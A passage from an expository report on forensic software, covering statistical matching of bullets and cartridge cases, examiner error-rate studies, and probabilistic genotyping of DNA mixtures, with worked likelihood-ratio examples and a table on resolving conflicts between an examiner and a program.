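Other cells had failed only because, by chance, they correlated slightly better at a wrong angle. The improved version therefore looks for an angle at which many cells agree, and compares the first image with the second, then the second with the first. If both comparisons give the same narrow range of angles, the program counts every cell that fits there. This added nine cells in the example.

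Tong and colleagues tested the method on 40 cartridge cases fired with ten consecutively made pistol slides, which are more likely to share subclass marks. Of the 780 possible pairs, 63 came from the same slide and 717 from different ones, and the program classified all of them correctly. With the improvement, the lowest count for a same-slide pair rose from 6 to 11 in ordinary optical images and from 8 to 12 in three-dimensional scans.

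This is a good result on a small set. The 717 different-slide pairs come from only ten slides, so they are not independent, and even if they were, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about 1 in 240. The developers also tested the improvement on the images they had used to validate the original method. The count depends on settings that each user chooses, so a count from one laboratory means little in another. *Deep Learning for Forensic Identification of Source* (2025), for example, used a correlation threshold of 50% and reported matching cells as a share of 128.

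### A machine-learning score for bullets

Hare, Hofmann and Carriquiry (2016) developed an open-source method for matching bullets, described in *Automatic Matching of Bullet Land Impressions*. It starts with a scan of one land impression.

1. The program takes a cross-section near the base of the bullet and compares it with another 25 micrometres higher. If the two correlate at less than 0.95, the surface is probably damaged there, and the program moves up until it finds a stable area.
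2. It cuts off the raised shoulders at each side, fits a smooth curve to the rest and subtracts it. This removes the roundness of the bullet and leaves the scratches, which the researchers call the signature.
3. It slides two signatures along each other to find the shift with the highest correlation.
4. It marks the peaks and valleys in both and notes which ones coincide.
5. It calculates a set of features, including the correlation, the number of peaks and valleys that match or fail to match, and the longest unbroken run of matches.
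6. A random forest turns the features into a score from 0 to 1.

A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the data, such as whether the correlation exceeds a certain value, and then classifies the pair as a match or a non-match. The program builds each tree from a different random selection of known pairs, and the score is based on the results of all 300 trees.

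Examiners have counted runs of matching striae since the 1950s, and Hare and colleagues tested how useful that count is. The longest run averaged 8.5 for pairs of land impressions from the same barrel and 2.3 for pairs from different barrels, but one pair from different barrels had a run of 12. In their random forest, the longest run was only the sixth most useful feature, well behind the correlation, which nobody can judge by eye.

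The test bullets came from ten consecutively rifled Ruger barrels. The program set aside four scratched land impressions, leaving 10,384 pairs, of which 172 were from the same barrel. The finished forest classified every pair correctly, but it had learned from those same pairs. In a fairer test, which checked each tree on the third of the data it had not used, the program missed 22.7% of the same-barrel pairs (about 39) and wrongly matched about 1 of the other 10,212.

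Hare and colleagues think these rates are too pessimistic for the bullets in the study. The rates may be too optimistic for other guns, since the held-out pairs came from the same ten barrels. Missing a land impression matters less because each bullet has six. When the researchers required two matching lands before declaring a match, even a single decision tree made no mistakes on whole bullets. They still warned that a set of 35 bullets was not realistic and that a cut-off of 0.5 would probably be wrong for a criminal case.

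In a later step, the program finds the rotation at which the lands of the two bullets correspond best and averages their scores. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) describes this step and gives the example of a bullet that scores 0.976 against a test shot. The score is a share of votes and depends on the pairs used in training, but a juror could easily misread it as a 97.6% probability that the gun fired the bullet. The score needs a further step before it can measure the strength of the evidence.

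### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

That step uses two collections of scores, one from pairs fired by the same gun and one from pairs fired by different guns. Suppose that a trace and a test shot get a score that falls in a certain narrow range. Scores in that range occur in 10% of the same-gun pairs and 0.05% of the different-gun pairs. Then

likelihood ratio = 0.10 / 0.0005 = 200

The score is 200 times more probable if the suspect's gun fired the cartridge than if another gun did. A higher score can be less probable in both cases and still give a larger ratio between the two probabilities.

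When the program works with exact scores instead of ranges, it fits a curve to each collection of scores and uses the ratio of the curves' heights, rather than the ratio of tail areas that FRStat uses. Song, Chen and colleagues proposed this procedure for matching-cell counts. *Comparison and interpretation of impressed marks left by a firearm* (Riva, Mattijssen and colleagues, 2020) uses it with three similarity scores for the firing-pin mark and three for the breech-face mark, compressed into two numbers.

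The method is weakest where the curves are close to zero. In one test, the system of Riva and colleagues gave an average ratio of about 10^23. It had 3,081 different-gun pairs from 79 pistols for each brand of ammunition, too few to show that a score occurs less than once in 10^23 comparisons. The ratio came from the shape of the fitted curve beyond the last real data. Riva and colleagues acknowledge that their curves can be too low in the tails, making the ratios too high. In *Automated interpretation of firearm mark comparison results*, Baiker-Sørensen, Alberink and colleagues addressed this by setting a minimum and maximum ratio where reference data are scarce, and by reporting an uncertainty with each result.

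Like FRStat, both systems also produce a similarity score that does not reflect whether the features that agree are rare. In *Forensic comparison of fired cartridge cases*, Basu, Bolton-King and Morrison (2022) worked on extracting features of the marks so that a program can calculate the ratio directly from them.

### Which guns belong in the comparison

The figure of 0.05% in the example depends on which guns are in the collection. If the collection includes every kind of 9 mm pistol, most pairs will look quite different and high scores will be rare. But the examiner has usually already excluded most of those pistols by their class characteristics, so the realistic alternative is another pistol of the same design. Suppose that among such pistols, some of them finished with the same tool, the score occurs in 1% of different-gun pairs. The likelihood ratio is then 0.10 / 0.01 = 10, which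 makes the same marks and score twenty times weaker as evidence.

Ammunition matters too, because harder or smoother metal takes marks differently. Riva and colleagues fired four brands from their pistols and calculated how often the likelihood ratio favoured the wrong proposition. The table gives their results when seven test shots represent the suspect's gun.

| Ammunition | Same gun, ratio below 1 | Different guns, ratio above 1 |
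|---|---|---|
| Geco Sintox | 0% | 0.12% |
| Geco | 10.0% | 3.1% |
| Fiocchi | 12.0% | 5.0% |
| Winchester | 30.7% | 7.1% |

Firing 60 test shots instead of seven did not lower these rates, so a busy laboratory could save time by firing only seven. Pooling the brands did not solve the problem. Ratios from a mixed collection agreed closely with ratios from the right brand for Geco Sintox, but often diverged for Winchester. The researchers found no way round this and concluded that the trace, the test shots and the reference collection must all involve the same ammunition.

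Newer studies are therefore larger or more specific. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Objective evaluation of similarity scores derived by Evofinder® system*, collected 2,996 bullets from 1,000 pistols of a single Chinese model and found that a commercial system distinguished them very well. Baiker-Sørensen and colleagues built their system for one common combination, Glock pistols with Fiocchi ammunition. Law and Luehr (2024) fired six brands of ammunition from each of ten casework guns, 300 shots in all, because algorithms need testing on the variety of guns and ammunition that laboratories receive. Each collection helps with cases that resemble it, but an examiner with an old revolver and an unfamiliar cartridge would have no suitable data.

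### Tests of firearm examiners

A program's error rate is of little use unless it can be compared with that of the examiners it would assist. Many older studies of examiners used closed sets, in which every bullet came from one of the guns provided. This makes the task easier because an examiner can pick the closest candidate and be right. PCAST's 2016 review found only two studies that at least partly avoided this design.

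One study, from the Miami-Dade police laboratory, gave 165 examiners 15 samples each, two of them from a gun that was not in the set. On those two, the examiners made 188 correct eliminations, 4 false identifications and 138 inconclusive calls. The other study, from the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, used independent pairs. For pairs from different guns, its examiners gave 1,443 conclusive answers, 22 of which were false identifications, and 735 inconclusive answers. PCAST considered only the Ames study well designed, and did not think one study was enough to call the method valid.

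Monson, Smith and Peters (2023), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, reported on a later FBI study with 173 examiners and 8,640 comparisons. The examiners made 20 false identifications of bullets and 26 of cartridge cases, a rate below 1% for each. They also made 41 false eliminations of bullets and 25 of cartridge cases. As with fingerprints, errors were unevenly spread among examiners. The worst performer on bullets wrongly matched 4 of 18 non-matching sets.

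Examiners can do much worse. The psychologist Nicholas Scurich and the neuroscientist Thomas Albright analysed a 2023 commercial proficiency test in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026). About 280 examiners had to say whether a known gun had fired each of four bullets, and it had fired none of them. One bullet had obviously different rifling marks, and 98% of the examiners ruled it out. The other three came from a single gun whose marks were harder to distinguish from the known gun's. For those bullets, 19.2% of the answers were false identifications, 48.5% were inconclusive and 32.4% were correct.

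A committee of the examiners' association concluded that nobody had mixed up the samples and the errors were real. Some examiners had treated a lack of disagreement as agreement. Others had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive results and guessed. The three bullets shared a source, so an examiner who was wrong about one would probably be wrong about all of them. A single hard test also can't be used to estimate the error rate in casework. But error rates on these tests are normally 1% or less, and examiners cite those rates in court. According to Scurich and Albright, the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier.

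### How to count inconclusive answers

Inconclusive answers are so common in these studies that the error rate depends mostly on how one handles them. The table shows the error rate for different-gun comparisons under three ways of handling them, excluding the easy bullet in the 2023 test.

| Test | Inconclusive | False identifications among all answers | Among conclusive answers only | If inconclusive counts as an identification |
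|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami-Dade | 41.8% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 43.0% |
| Ames | 33.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 34.8% |
| 2023 proficiency test | 48.5% | 19.2% | 37.2% | 67.6% |

PCAST favoured calculating error rates from conclusive answers only. It imagined a method that gives 990 inconclusive results and 10 false positives in 1,000 trials. Reporting a 1% error rate would be misleading, because every conclusive answer was wrong. According to AFTE's *Court Citations*, one court used this approach, found error rates of up to 2% and admitted the examiner's testimony with limits.

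Some researchers would go further and count an inconclusive answer as an error when the guns were different. They argue that study designers supply samples with enough detail for a correct elimination, so an examiner who doesn't eliminate has made a mistake. Others reply that a gun may mark poorly, in which case "inconclusive" is the most accurate answer. According to the National Academies guide, the US Food and Drug Administration's practical rule for medical tests is to report two rates, one counting unclear results as negative and the other counting them as positive. For the Ames study, these would be 1.0% and 34.8%.

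A jury that has heard an identification needs to know how often examiners identify the wrong gun. The second and third columns come closer to measuring this. The wide range does not mean that a third of identifications are wrong. The last column matters to someone whose gun did not fire the shot and who needs an elimination. In the 2023 test, such a person would have got one about a third of the time.

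Likelihood ratios partly solve this problem, because every answer can have one. Suppose that examiners call 10% of same-gun pairs and 40% of different-gun pairs inconclusive. An inconclusive answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which is mild evidence that the guns were different, although a jury would probably take it as neutral. Guyll and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, calculated such ratios for each type of decision. Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024), in *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, used the spread of examiners' answers in the FBI study to estimate a ratio for each pair of items. Some of these ratios were below 10, which is far weaker evidence than AFTE's rule implies when it describes another source as a "practical impossibility".

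### Software and examiners on the same cases

Few studies have set software and examiners the same task. Hare and colleagues compared their program with 507 people who had examined the same set of Ruger bullets. The participants failed to reach a conclusion on 8 of 7,605 bullets, and the program matched all 15 it was given. This is weak evidence that software is better, because the participants' 8 inconclusive results were not wrong answers, the program had been trained on those bullets, and the set was closed, meaning that every bullet had a match.

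Riva and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which a specialist prepared seven cases with guns that had not been used to develop the system. Eight qualified examiners compared the cartridge cases in their usual way, while an operator who did not know the answers ran the software. The examiners' conclusions were correct in all seven cases, and the software's in five.

In one of the other two, different guns had firing pins of similar overall shape. The breech-face marks correctly favoured different guns, but the combined score gave more weight to the firing-pin marks and wrongly favoured a single gun. In the other, the two firing-pin marks differed so much that the reference collection contained nothing like them, so the software could provide little information.

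The specific disagreements are more informative than the totals. In one case the software gave a ratio of about 100 million for the firing-pin marks, while seven of the eight examiners thought those marks favoured neither side. The scan had picked up fine detail that was hard to see under the microscope. In another case the examiners relied on scratches on the sloping side of the firing-pin dent, an area the software had cut out before its comparison. The software and the examiners each used evidence that the other lacked, which is a good argument for using both.

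Seven cases are too few to support a ranking. The examiners never saw the software's results, so the study did not test whether seeing a score improves their decisions.

For casework, Riva and colleagues propose that the examiner first check that the marks come from the gun, because some scratches on a primer date from its manufacture and the software cannot distinguish them. If the score is very improbable under both propositions, the examiner sets the ratio aside but keeps it in the file with an explanation. This rule caught the misleading firing-pin result in the first of the two failed cases, but not the combined score based on it. The examiner still compares the marks visually and considers the ratio while evaluating them. The proposal does not require the examiner to record an opinion before seeing the ratio, so a ratio of 100 million could change what the examiner sees in the marks.

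### Use in casework

Laboratories have adopted three-dimensional scanners faster than they have adopted the scores. The FBI has used the scanners in casework since 2017, and the Forensic Technology Center of Excellence (2024) describes them as increasingly commonplace. Much of this use is virtual microscopy, in which an examiner looks at scans on a screen instead of metal under a microscope. The examiner still judges by eye and can do so without a score.

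Examiners often have access to the scores, however. Law and Luehr note that the instruments typically come with comparison algorithms, and a 2022 forum run by RTI International included a session on using one such system, Cadre, in casework. It is unclear how many US examiners look at the scores, or whether they look before or after forming an opinion.

Some European laboratories already report firearm comparisons in terms of likelihood ratios. *Cartridge case and bullet comparison*, by Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, gives examples from three institutes, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute's firearms section has adopted the approach. Such reports do not require software, because examiners can use their judgement to choose a phrase from a verbal scale, such as that the findings are "far more probable" if the gun fired the cartridge. In 2020, the Swiss and Dutch team behind the seven-case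 test described its system as a step towards operational use.

No court appears to have ruled on a firearm-mark score. The firearms decisions in the National Academies guide concern what examiners may say about their own comparisons. The limits on an examiner's testimony in *U.S. v. Green* (2024) referred to the lack of a "generally accepted statistical method for conveying the weight of an identification". A laboratory that reported a likelihood ratio would have to persuade a court to treat its method as an exception.

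The shortage of reference data is probably the largest obstacle. CSAFE described a project to scan 15 cartridge cases from each of about 3,000 firearms in five laboratories' collections and publish the scans through NIST. In May 2025, however, several professional bodies reported in the International Association for Identification's *NIST Forensic Programs Terminated* (2025) that NIST's work on firearm databases, algorithms and statistics had been terminated. They warned that without the databases and further work on methods, three-dimensional examination would not produce valid and reliable results.

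## Software whose number becomes the conclusion: DNA mixtures

Many laboratories report a likelihood ratio calculated by a program as their conclusion about a DNA mixture, a sample that contains DNA from two or more people. Laboratories seldom report a program's score for a bullet. Examiners, called analysts in DNA laboratories, prepare the data for the program and check the result.

### What a DNA profile records

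A forensic DNA profile describes a very small part of a person's genome. Current tests examine 20 to 24 locations or more, according to the NIST review *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024). At each location, or marker, a short sequence repeats several times, and the number of repeats varies between people. Analysts call each version an allele and name it after its number of repeats. Everyone inherits one allele from each parent, and the pair is the person's genotype at that marker. Someone who inherits 12 repeats from one parent and 13 from the other has the genotype 12,13.

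The laboratory makes millions of copies of these stretches of DNA, labels them with fluorescent dye and separates them by length, which produces a chart of peaks. A peak's position shows which allele it represents, and its height is roughly proportional to the amount of that allele in the copied DNA.

A good sample from one person has one or two peaks at each marker, and different laboratories will read the same profile from it. A match to such a profile is very strong evidence because the markers vary almost independently. If one person in ten had the matching genotype at each of 20 markers, only about one in 10^20 would match at all of them.

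### Why mixtures defeat unaided reading

In the 1980s a laboratory needed a stain about the size of a US quarter to get a DNA profile. A few skin cells on a door handle can now be enough, but many people touch a door handle, so the sample may contain DNA from several of them. Butler and colleagues compare such a mixture to several fingerprints left on top of one another, with no way to tell which ridge belongs to which print.

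More than two peaks at several markers usually mean that more than one person contributed. Working out who contributed which peaks is much harder. People share alleles, so a single peak can contain DNA from two or three contributors. The copying process also slips occasionally and produces stutter, a small false peak that is usually one repeat shorter than the real allele. A stutter peak can look exactly like a true allele from someone who left very little DNA. When there is little DNA, an allele may fail to appear (drop-out), or a stray one may appear (drop-in).

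The number of possible explanations grows quickly. If a marker has three visible peaks and the analyst allows for one more allele that dropped out, each contributor could have any of ten genotypes. Three contributors could then have 1,000 combinations at that marker alone.

US laboratories long relied on a simpler calculation, the combined probability of inclusion. It gives the proportion of the population whose alleles all appear somewhere in the mixture. If the peaks are a, b and c, and each allele has a frequency of 0.1, the answer is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)², or 9%. This method ignores peak heights and does not work if an allele has dropped out. It also gives the same figure for every suspect who fits, however well that person's genotype explains the peaks.

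*First impressions matter*, an article on statistical reporting of fingerprints, describes another danger in the older DNA methods. If analysts commit to one reading of a mixture and then calculate how rare it is, the figure can be biased because it leaves out all the other possible readings.

### From peak heights to a likelihood ratio

Probabilistic genotyping keeps all the readings and weights them by how well they explain the data. Discrete, or semi-continuous, programs consider only which alleles are present and how likely drop-out and drop-in are. Continuous programs also use the peak heights. The best known are STRmix (from New Zealand's public forensic institute), TrueAllele (from the US company Cybergenetics) and the open-source EuroForMix.

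In STRmix, the calculation runs roughly as follows.

1. The analyst enters the peaks and the number of people who contributed.
2. The program proposes a genotype set, which assigns a genotype to every contributor. It also proposes how much DNA each person left and how badly that DNA has degraded.
3. It calculates the peak heights that this proposal would produce, including stutter, and compares them with the real ones.
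4. It changes the proposal slightly and repeats the comparison many thousands of times, returning more often to proposals that fit well. The share of the time it spends on a genotype set becomes that set's weight.
5. It compares the weighted sets with the suspect's profile and calculates a likelihood ratio.

The random search in the fourth step is a Markov chain Monte Carlo simulation. Because it is random, a second run on the same data gives a slightly different ratio. Training slides in the State of Indiana's *STRmix Contributor Training 2017* (2017) list nine weights, ranging from 0.48 to 0.0003.

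If S₁, S₂ and so on are the possible genotype sets and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, then

likelihood ratio = Σ wⱼ × P(Sⱼ | H1) / Σ wⱼ × P(Sⱼ | H2)

H1 is the proposition that the suspect contributed, and H2 is that an unknown person did instead. P(Sⱼ | H1) is the probability that the contributors have the genotypes in set j if the suspect is one of them. P(Sⱼ | H2) is calculated from how common the genotypes are in the population. The weights depend on the peaks, not on the suspect's profile, which is used only in the last step.

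### One marker, two models

Suppose a swab from a victim's skin contains DNA from the victim and one other person. At one marker the victim's genotype is ab, and the chart has peaks at a, b and c, with heights of 1,050, 1,000 and 200 units. The other person must have supplied c, so their genotype could be cc, ac or bc.

If the other person is cc, the a and b peaks both come only from the victim and should be about equal, which they nearly are. If the person is ac, the a peak should be about 200 units taller than b, but it is only 50 units taller. If the person is bc, the b peak should be about 200 units taller than a, but it is shorter. Peak heights vary by chance, so none of the three genotypes is impossible. A program might give cc, ac and bc weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

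Each allele has a frequency of 0.1, so 1% of people are cc (0.1 × 0.1), 2% are ac (2 × 0.1 × 0.1) and 2% are bc. Under H2, the sum is

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.014

Now suppose that the suspect is bc. Under H1 the only possible set is the one in which the second person is bc, so the top of the formula is simply its weight:

likelihood ratio = 0.1 / 0.014 ≈ 7

Although bc is the worst of the three explanations, the peaks are about seven times more probable if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did, because few people carry c and the suspect is one of them.

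A second program might use different assumptions about how much peak heights vary and give bc much less weight, with weights of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01. The bottom of the formula is then 0.0131, and the suspect's ratio is 0.01 / 0.0131, or about 0.76, which is slight evidence that the suspect did not contribute.

| Suspect's genotype | Weight in the first model | Likelihood ratio | Weight in the second model | Likelihood ratio |
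|---|---|---|---|---|
| cc | 0.6 | 43 | 0.69 | 53 |
| ac | 0.3 | 21 | 0.30 | 23 |
| bc | 0.1 | 7 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

The models give nearly the same likelihood ratio when a suspect's DNA profile fits the peaks well, but different ratios when it fits badly. The programs multiply the ratios from all the markers, so small differences compound. If one model gave twice the other's ratio at each of 20 markers, the final results would differ by a factor of about a million.

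### What the analyst still chooses

The program needs several inputs that the peaks alone do not settle.

The first is the number of contributors. Five alleles at a marker must come from at least three people, but a fourth person can go unnoticed if they share alleles with the others, and stutter can be mistaken for an additional person's DNA. Most programs require a single number, but *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, reports that STRmix can now allow for uncertainty between two consecutive numbers, such as three and four.

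The analyst or the laboratory also sets a threshold, and the program ignores any peak below it. A high threshold keeps out noise but discards real alleles from people who left little DNA. At a threshold of 50 units, the program treats a real allele with a peak of 45 as missing.

The choice of propositions can matter more than either of these. Butler and colleagues cite a textbook example with only two markers. The likelihood ratio is 1,144 when the alternative to the suspect is an unrelated person, with an allowance for distant shared ancestry. It is 8 when the alternative is the suspect's untested brother, because brothers often share alleles. If the analyst can assume that the victim contributed, the ratio rises to 4,143.

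Both propositions normally concern whose DNA is in the sample, not how it got there. Someone can pick up the suspect's DNA in a handshake and leave it on a knife, so a large likelihood ratio cannot show that the suspect touched the knife.

Finally, the analyst decides whether to accept the run. The program prints diagnostic figures, and the analyst checks whether the weights and proportions look reasonable. If they don't, the analyst can repeat the run, extend it, change the number of contributors or have the laboratory copy the DNA again.

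### Validation and its limits

Laboratories test these programs on mixtures that they make from known people's DNA. *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke, 2022) reports more than 2,600 analyses of over 280 mixtures from two to five people. Thirty-one laboratories pooled STRmix results from 2,825 mixtures, and *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* describes the ratios as consistent across testing kits, instruments and mixture proportions.

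One common check is whether the ratio moves in the expected direction. In New York City's validation of STRmix on single-person samples, the ratio for the true contributor rose with the amount of DNA and levelled off once the profile was complete. Butler and colleagues accept such trends as a starting point, but a program's ratios could follow the trend perfectly and still be a thousand times too high.

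A better check uses people who did not contribute. If a program's probabilities are right, the average ratio for such people is 1, because

Σ P(E | H2) × [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)] = Σ P(E | H1) = 1

where the sum runs over every result E that the test could produce. It follows that at most one non-contributor in a thousand can get a ratio of 1,000 or more, since otherwise the average would be above 1. A laboratory can test this by comparing its mixtures with thousands of people who had nothing to do with them. But a direct test of a ratio of a billion would take more than a billion comparisons, and reported ratios often go far beyond that. Laws of inheritance and population data support very large ratios for a clean profile from one person. For a mixture, they also depend on the program's model of peak heights.

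Researchers have also compared programs and laboratories with each other. Butler and colleagues collected 20 comparisons of software, including these three.

| Comparison | Material | Difference between the ratios |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix at three laboratories, with identical input files | 265 profiles from one to six people | Within a factor of 10 for over 92% |
| STRmix and EuroForMix | 129 mixtures from two to four people | Within a factor of 100 for 84% of known contributors without rare alleles |
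| STRmix and TrueAllele | 152 comparisons from 48 mixtures | Within a factor of 100 for 52%, and at least 10,000 for 26% |

Large differences do not always matter. For one three-person mixture, MaSTR gave a ratio of about 10^28 and EuroForMix about 10^16, but either would be overwhelming evidence. In the comparison of STRmix with TrueAllele, many of the differences fell in a range that a laboratory would call uninformative. The researchers thought that 14 of the 152 (9%) could affect a conclusion about a person. These were mock samples, some deliberately difficult, so the 9% is not an estimate of how often the programs would conflict in casework.

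In the most extreme of these comparisons, TrueAllele's ratio was at least 10 million to one against the person having contributed, while STRmix's was at least a million to one in favour. One program therefore strongly supported the wrong proposition. The mixture came from four people, and the DNA of the person who contributed least had degraded. The programs differed most in how they treated missing alleles and stutter. When the researchers reran seven of the disputed mixtures through STRmix with a threshold of 10 units, as in TrueAllele, the two programs' ratios for people who had left little DNA moved closer together.

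Butler and colleagues set out to assess how reliable mixture interpretation is, but concluded that they could not give a general answer. There is no true likelihood ratio to compare a result with, and reliability varies with the number of people in the mixture, the amount of DNA and its condition. They also found that published validation summaries lacked the detail an outsider would need to check them. Several laboratories offered to show NIST their data privately, but the reviewers declined because the public would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratory.

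They still consider probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for deciding whose DNA is in a mixture, provided the laboratory has tested it on known samples as complex as the one in the case. Analysts' own proficiency tests mostly don't meet this standard, because they use DNA from one person or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA.

### When two programs disagree in a case

In *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023), William Thompson, an American researcher who studies forensic evidence, examined a federal drug case in California in which both leading programs had analysed the same item. STRmix calculated that the DNA evidence was 24 times more probable if the defendant had not contributed to it. TrueAllele calculated that the evidence was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million times more probable if the defendant had contributed, depending on the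 reference population.

Both results favoured the defendant, but by very different amounts. If the other evidence had made the odds even, the probability that he had contributed would be 4% using the STRmix figure and less than one in a million using TrueAllele's. On the verbal scale that the US Justice Department adopted in 2018, a ratio of 24 is "limited support" and a ratio above a million is "very strong support". GAO reported in 2021 that there were no standards for interpreting or communicating these ratios.

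Thompson examined the results marker by marker and traced the gap to differences in thresholds, modelling methods and estimated mixture proportions, and to an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used at some markers. He concluded that the results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions" and that the usual reports and testimony can mislead.

The developers of both programs objected. Perlin and colleagues (2024), in *Commentary on: Thompson WC*, pointed out that the results from both programs had supported excluding the defendant. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket Hat Case* summarises their main explanation, that the two programs received different amounts of data because STRmix applies a height threshold. Scientists connected with STRmix agreed that more similar inputs would give more similar outputs. They argued against trying different thresholds in a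 live case, because the analyst would get several ratios with no sound way to choose between them.

This explains the gap but doesn't remove the difficulty, because a defendant doesn't choose the threshold and the laboratory will normally report only one program's figure. Thompson had advised the prosecution and Mark Perlin runs the company that makes TrueAllele, so neither was disinterested. No jury had to choose between the two numbers, because prosecutors dropped the more serious charge and the case ended in a plea in March 2023.

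The disagreement was more serious in the prosecution of Oral "Nick" Hillary, a former college soccer coach accused of murdering a 12-year-old boy in Potsdam, New York, in 2011. The disputed DNA was a tiny amount from under the boy's fingernail. TrueAllele's analysis was inconclusive. The prosecutor then turned to STRmix and wanted to use its result as evidence that Hillary had contributed DNA to the sample.

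In August 2016 the judge refused to admit the STRmix result because the state police laboratory that had generated the data had not done its own validation of the program. A judge sitting without a jury acquitted Hillary the following month. The admissibility ruling did not decide which program was right, and nobody knows for certain whose DNA was under the fingernail. The case shows why a developer's own validation is not enough. The program needs settings that reflect how peaks vary in each laboratory, and settings from elsewhere can change the weights.

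### Errors in the code

Some differences between programs come from mistakes. New York City's medical examiner developed its own program, FST, and used it until about 2017. *Is your accuser me, or is it the software?* (Pullen-Blasnik, Eyal and Weissenbach, 2023) describes an audit of the source code that found FST left certain markers out of the calculation without the analyst's knowledge. This overstated the evidence against suspects. In the worked example, leaving out the marker with a ratio of 0.76 would raise the suspect's total by about a third.

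STRmix had coding errors that came to light in 2015 and 2017. Its developer later testified that the program's diagnostics open its internal processes to review. Diagnostics can show an analyst that a run went badly, but they are less useful for detecting an error that makes every run slightly wrong but still plausible. Researchers who compared EuroForMix's results with those of STRmix found a mistake in how EuroForMix handled stutter. This is a good reason for laboratories to test a second program even if they use only one in casework.

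It is not always clear what counts as an error. A defence lawyer told Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues about a change to one program's source code that had raised a likelihood ratio by 10 to 15 orders of magnitude. The company called this a modelling decision rather than a bug. Courts disagree about whether the defence may inspect the code, and without access, an outsider can hardly tell a bug from a modelling decision.

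The software's input also needs protection. Forensic Magazine's *Security Flaw Left Popular DNA Software Vulnerable to Hacking for 30 Years* reports that researchers found in 2026 that data files read by widely used DNA software had lacked safeguards against undetectable tampering. According to the article, the manufacturer knew of no case in which anyone had exploited this and has since added digital signatures.

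### Level 4 or a shared judgement

On Swofford and Champod's scale, probabilistic genotyping looks like level 4, because the software's output is the reported conclusion and the analyst oversees the procedure. *When algorithms testify*, a 2026 article on DNA evidence in court, emphasises that the process is not fully automatic and that the analyst oversees the important decisions. Whether this makes the judgement shared depends on how much the analyst's own reading of a mixture can change the number.

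Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues have the best evidence on this. In 2020 they interviewed ten analysts at one large city laboratory that used STRmix, and they also studied ten court opinions. The sample is small, and the researchers had to take notes because they could not record the interviews. They heard the analysts describe their work but did not watch them do it. Still, several analysts volunteered details that did not fit the official account.

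In that account, analysts described STRmix as only a tool, compared it to a calculator and said they made the final decision. One said they could do the calculations by hand, though it would take thousands of hours. But analysts also said they could not complete most cases without STRmix. Before the laboratory adopted it, an analyst who thought a suspect did not fit a mixture would exclude that person. Now the laboratory runs every comparison and bases the decision on the likelihood ratio.

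The analysts' dependence on the program was clearest when they thought it was wrong. One analyst had a mixture of two people's DNA in which one person had plainly left most of it, but STRmix did not find this major contributor. The analyst was not allowed to report a reading made by hand, so they changed the program's starting assumption from equal shares to 90% and 10%, and it then found the major contributor. Others repeated runs, let them go on longer or had the DNA copied again until the output made sense to them.

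Rerunning the program can be justified, because a random search can get stuck and a better starting point may help it reach an answer that it would eventually have found anyway. But an analyst who reruns only the surprising results will tend to get results that match expectations, much like a fingerprint examiner who marks more features only after a low FRStat ratio. The agreement then appears in the report as the program's finding. A laboratory can reduce this risk by having analysts accept or reject each run from its genotype weights before they see the suspect's profile, and by keeping a record of every rejected run.

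When an analyst can partly read a mixture, the conclusion is a judgement shared between the analyst and the software, although the report contains only the software's number. With a faint mixture from four people, the analyst's choice of settings still affects the likelihood ratio, but the analyst has no reading of their own to compare it with, and so has much less basis for saying that it looks wrong. The software's result therefore determines the conclusion in the cases where its assumptions matter most and people are least able to check them.

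The laboratory had several reasons to want a number. Changes to FBI guidelines around 2012 meant that analysts had to call a mixture inconclusive unless they had a statistic for the comparison. The program also settled arguments between colleagues. One analyst explained that nobody could take offence at a correction "because STRmix said it". Because different analysts handle different stages of a case, the output also made it easier for one of them to speak for the whole laboratory in court.

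In court, lawyers asked analysts how someone who was neither a statistician nor a programmer could vouch for the software's result. One analyst felt that the lawyers were trying to make analysts look like mere technicians. The defence lawyer the researchers interviewed described a laboratory that refused to rerun an analysis with a different number of contributors, even though experts disagreed about the number. The lawyer also recalled a capable analyst who was so afraid of misstating the likelihood ratio that she kept answering questions by reading out the same passage of her report.

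## What happens when examiner and software disagree

An analyst who distrusts a program's result for a faint DNA mixture seldom has their own interpretation to use instead. Fingerprint and firearm examiners usually do have their own, so a laboratory that gives them software must decide what to report when the examiner and the software disagree. Osborne wants laboratories to ask about such disagreements before they buy a system.

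### Possible rules for a conflict

The simplest rules give priority to either the examiner or the software. The examiner's opinion prevails at level 1 of Swofford and Champod's scale, and the software's result prevails under a strict threshold. A laboratory can also ask another examiner to decide, report the comparison as inconclusive, or report both results and tell the court that they disagree.

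To see how the rules differ, suppose an examiner and a program judge the same 1,000 same-source pairs and 1,000 different-source pairs, and the examiner does not see the program's answers.

| Answers | Same-source pairs | Different-source pairs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "same source" | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Only the examiner's is "same source" | 50 | 4 | 12.5 |
| Only the program's is "same source" | 40 | 15 | 2.7 |
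| Both "different sources" | 10 | 980 | 0.01 |

They disagree on 109 of the 2,000 pairs. The laboratory's results then depend on its rule for those pairs.

| Rule for conflicts | Correct identifications | False identifications | False exclusions | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner prevails | 950 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Program prevails | 940 | 16 | 60 | 0 |
| Another examiner decides, and is right 80% of the time | 972 | 5 | 28 | 0 |
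| Report as inconclusive | 900 | 1 | 10 | 109 |

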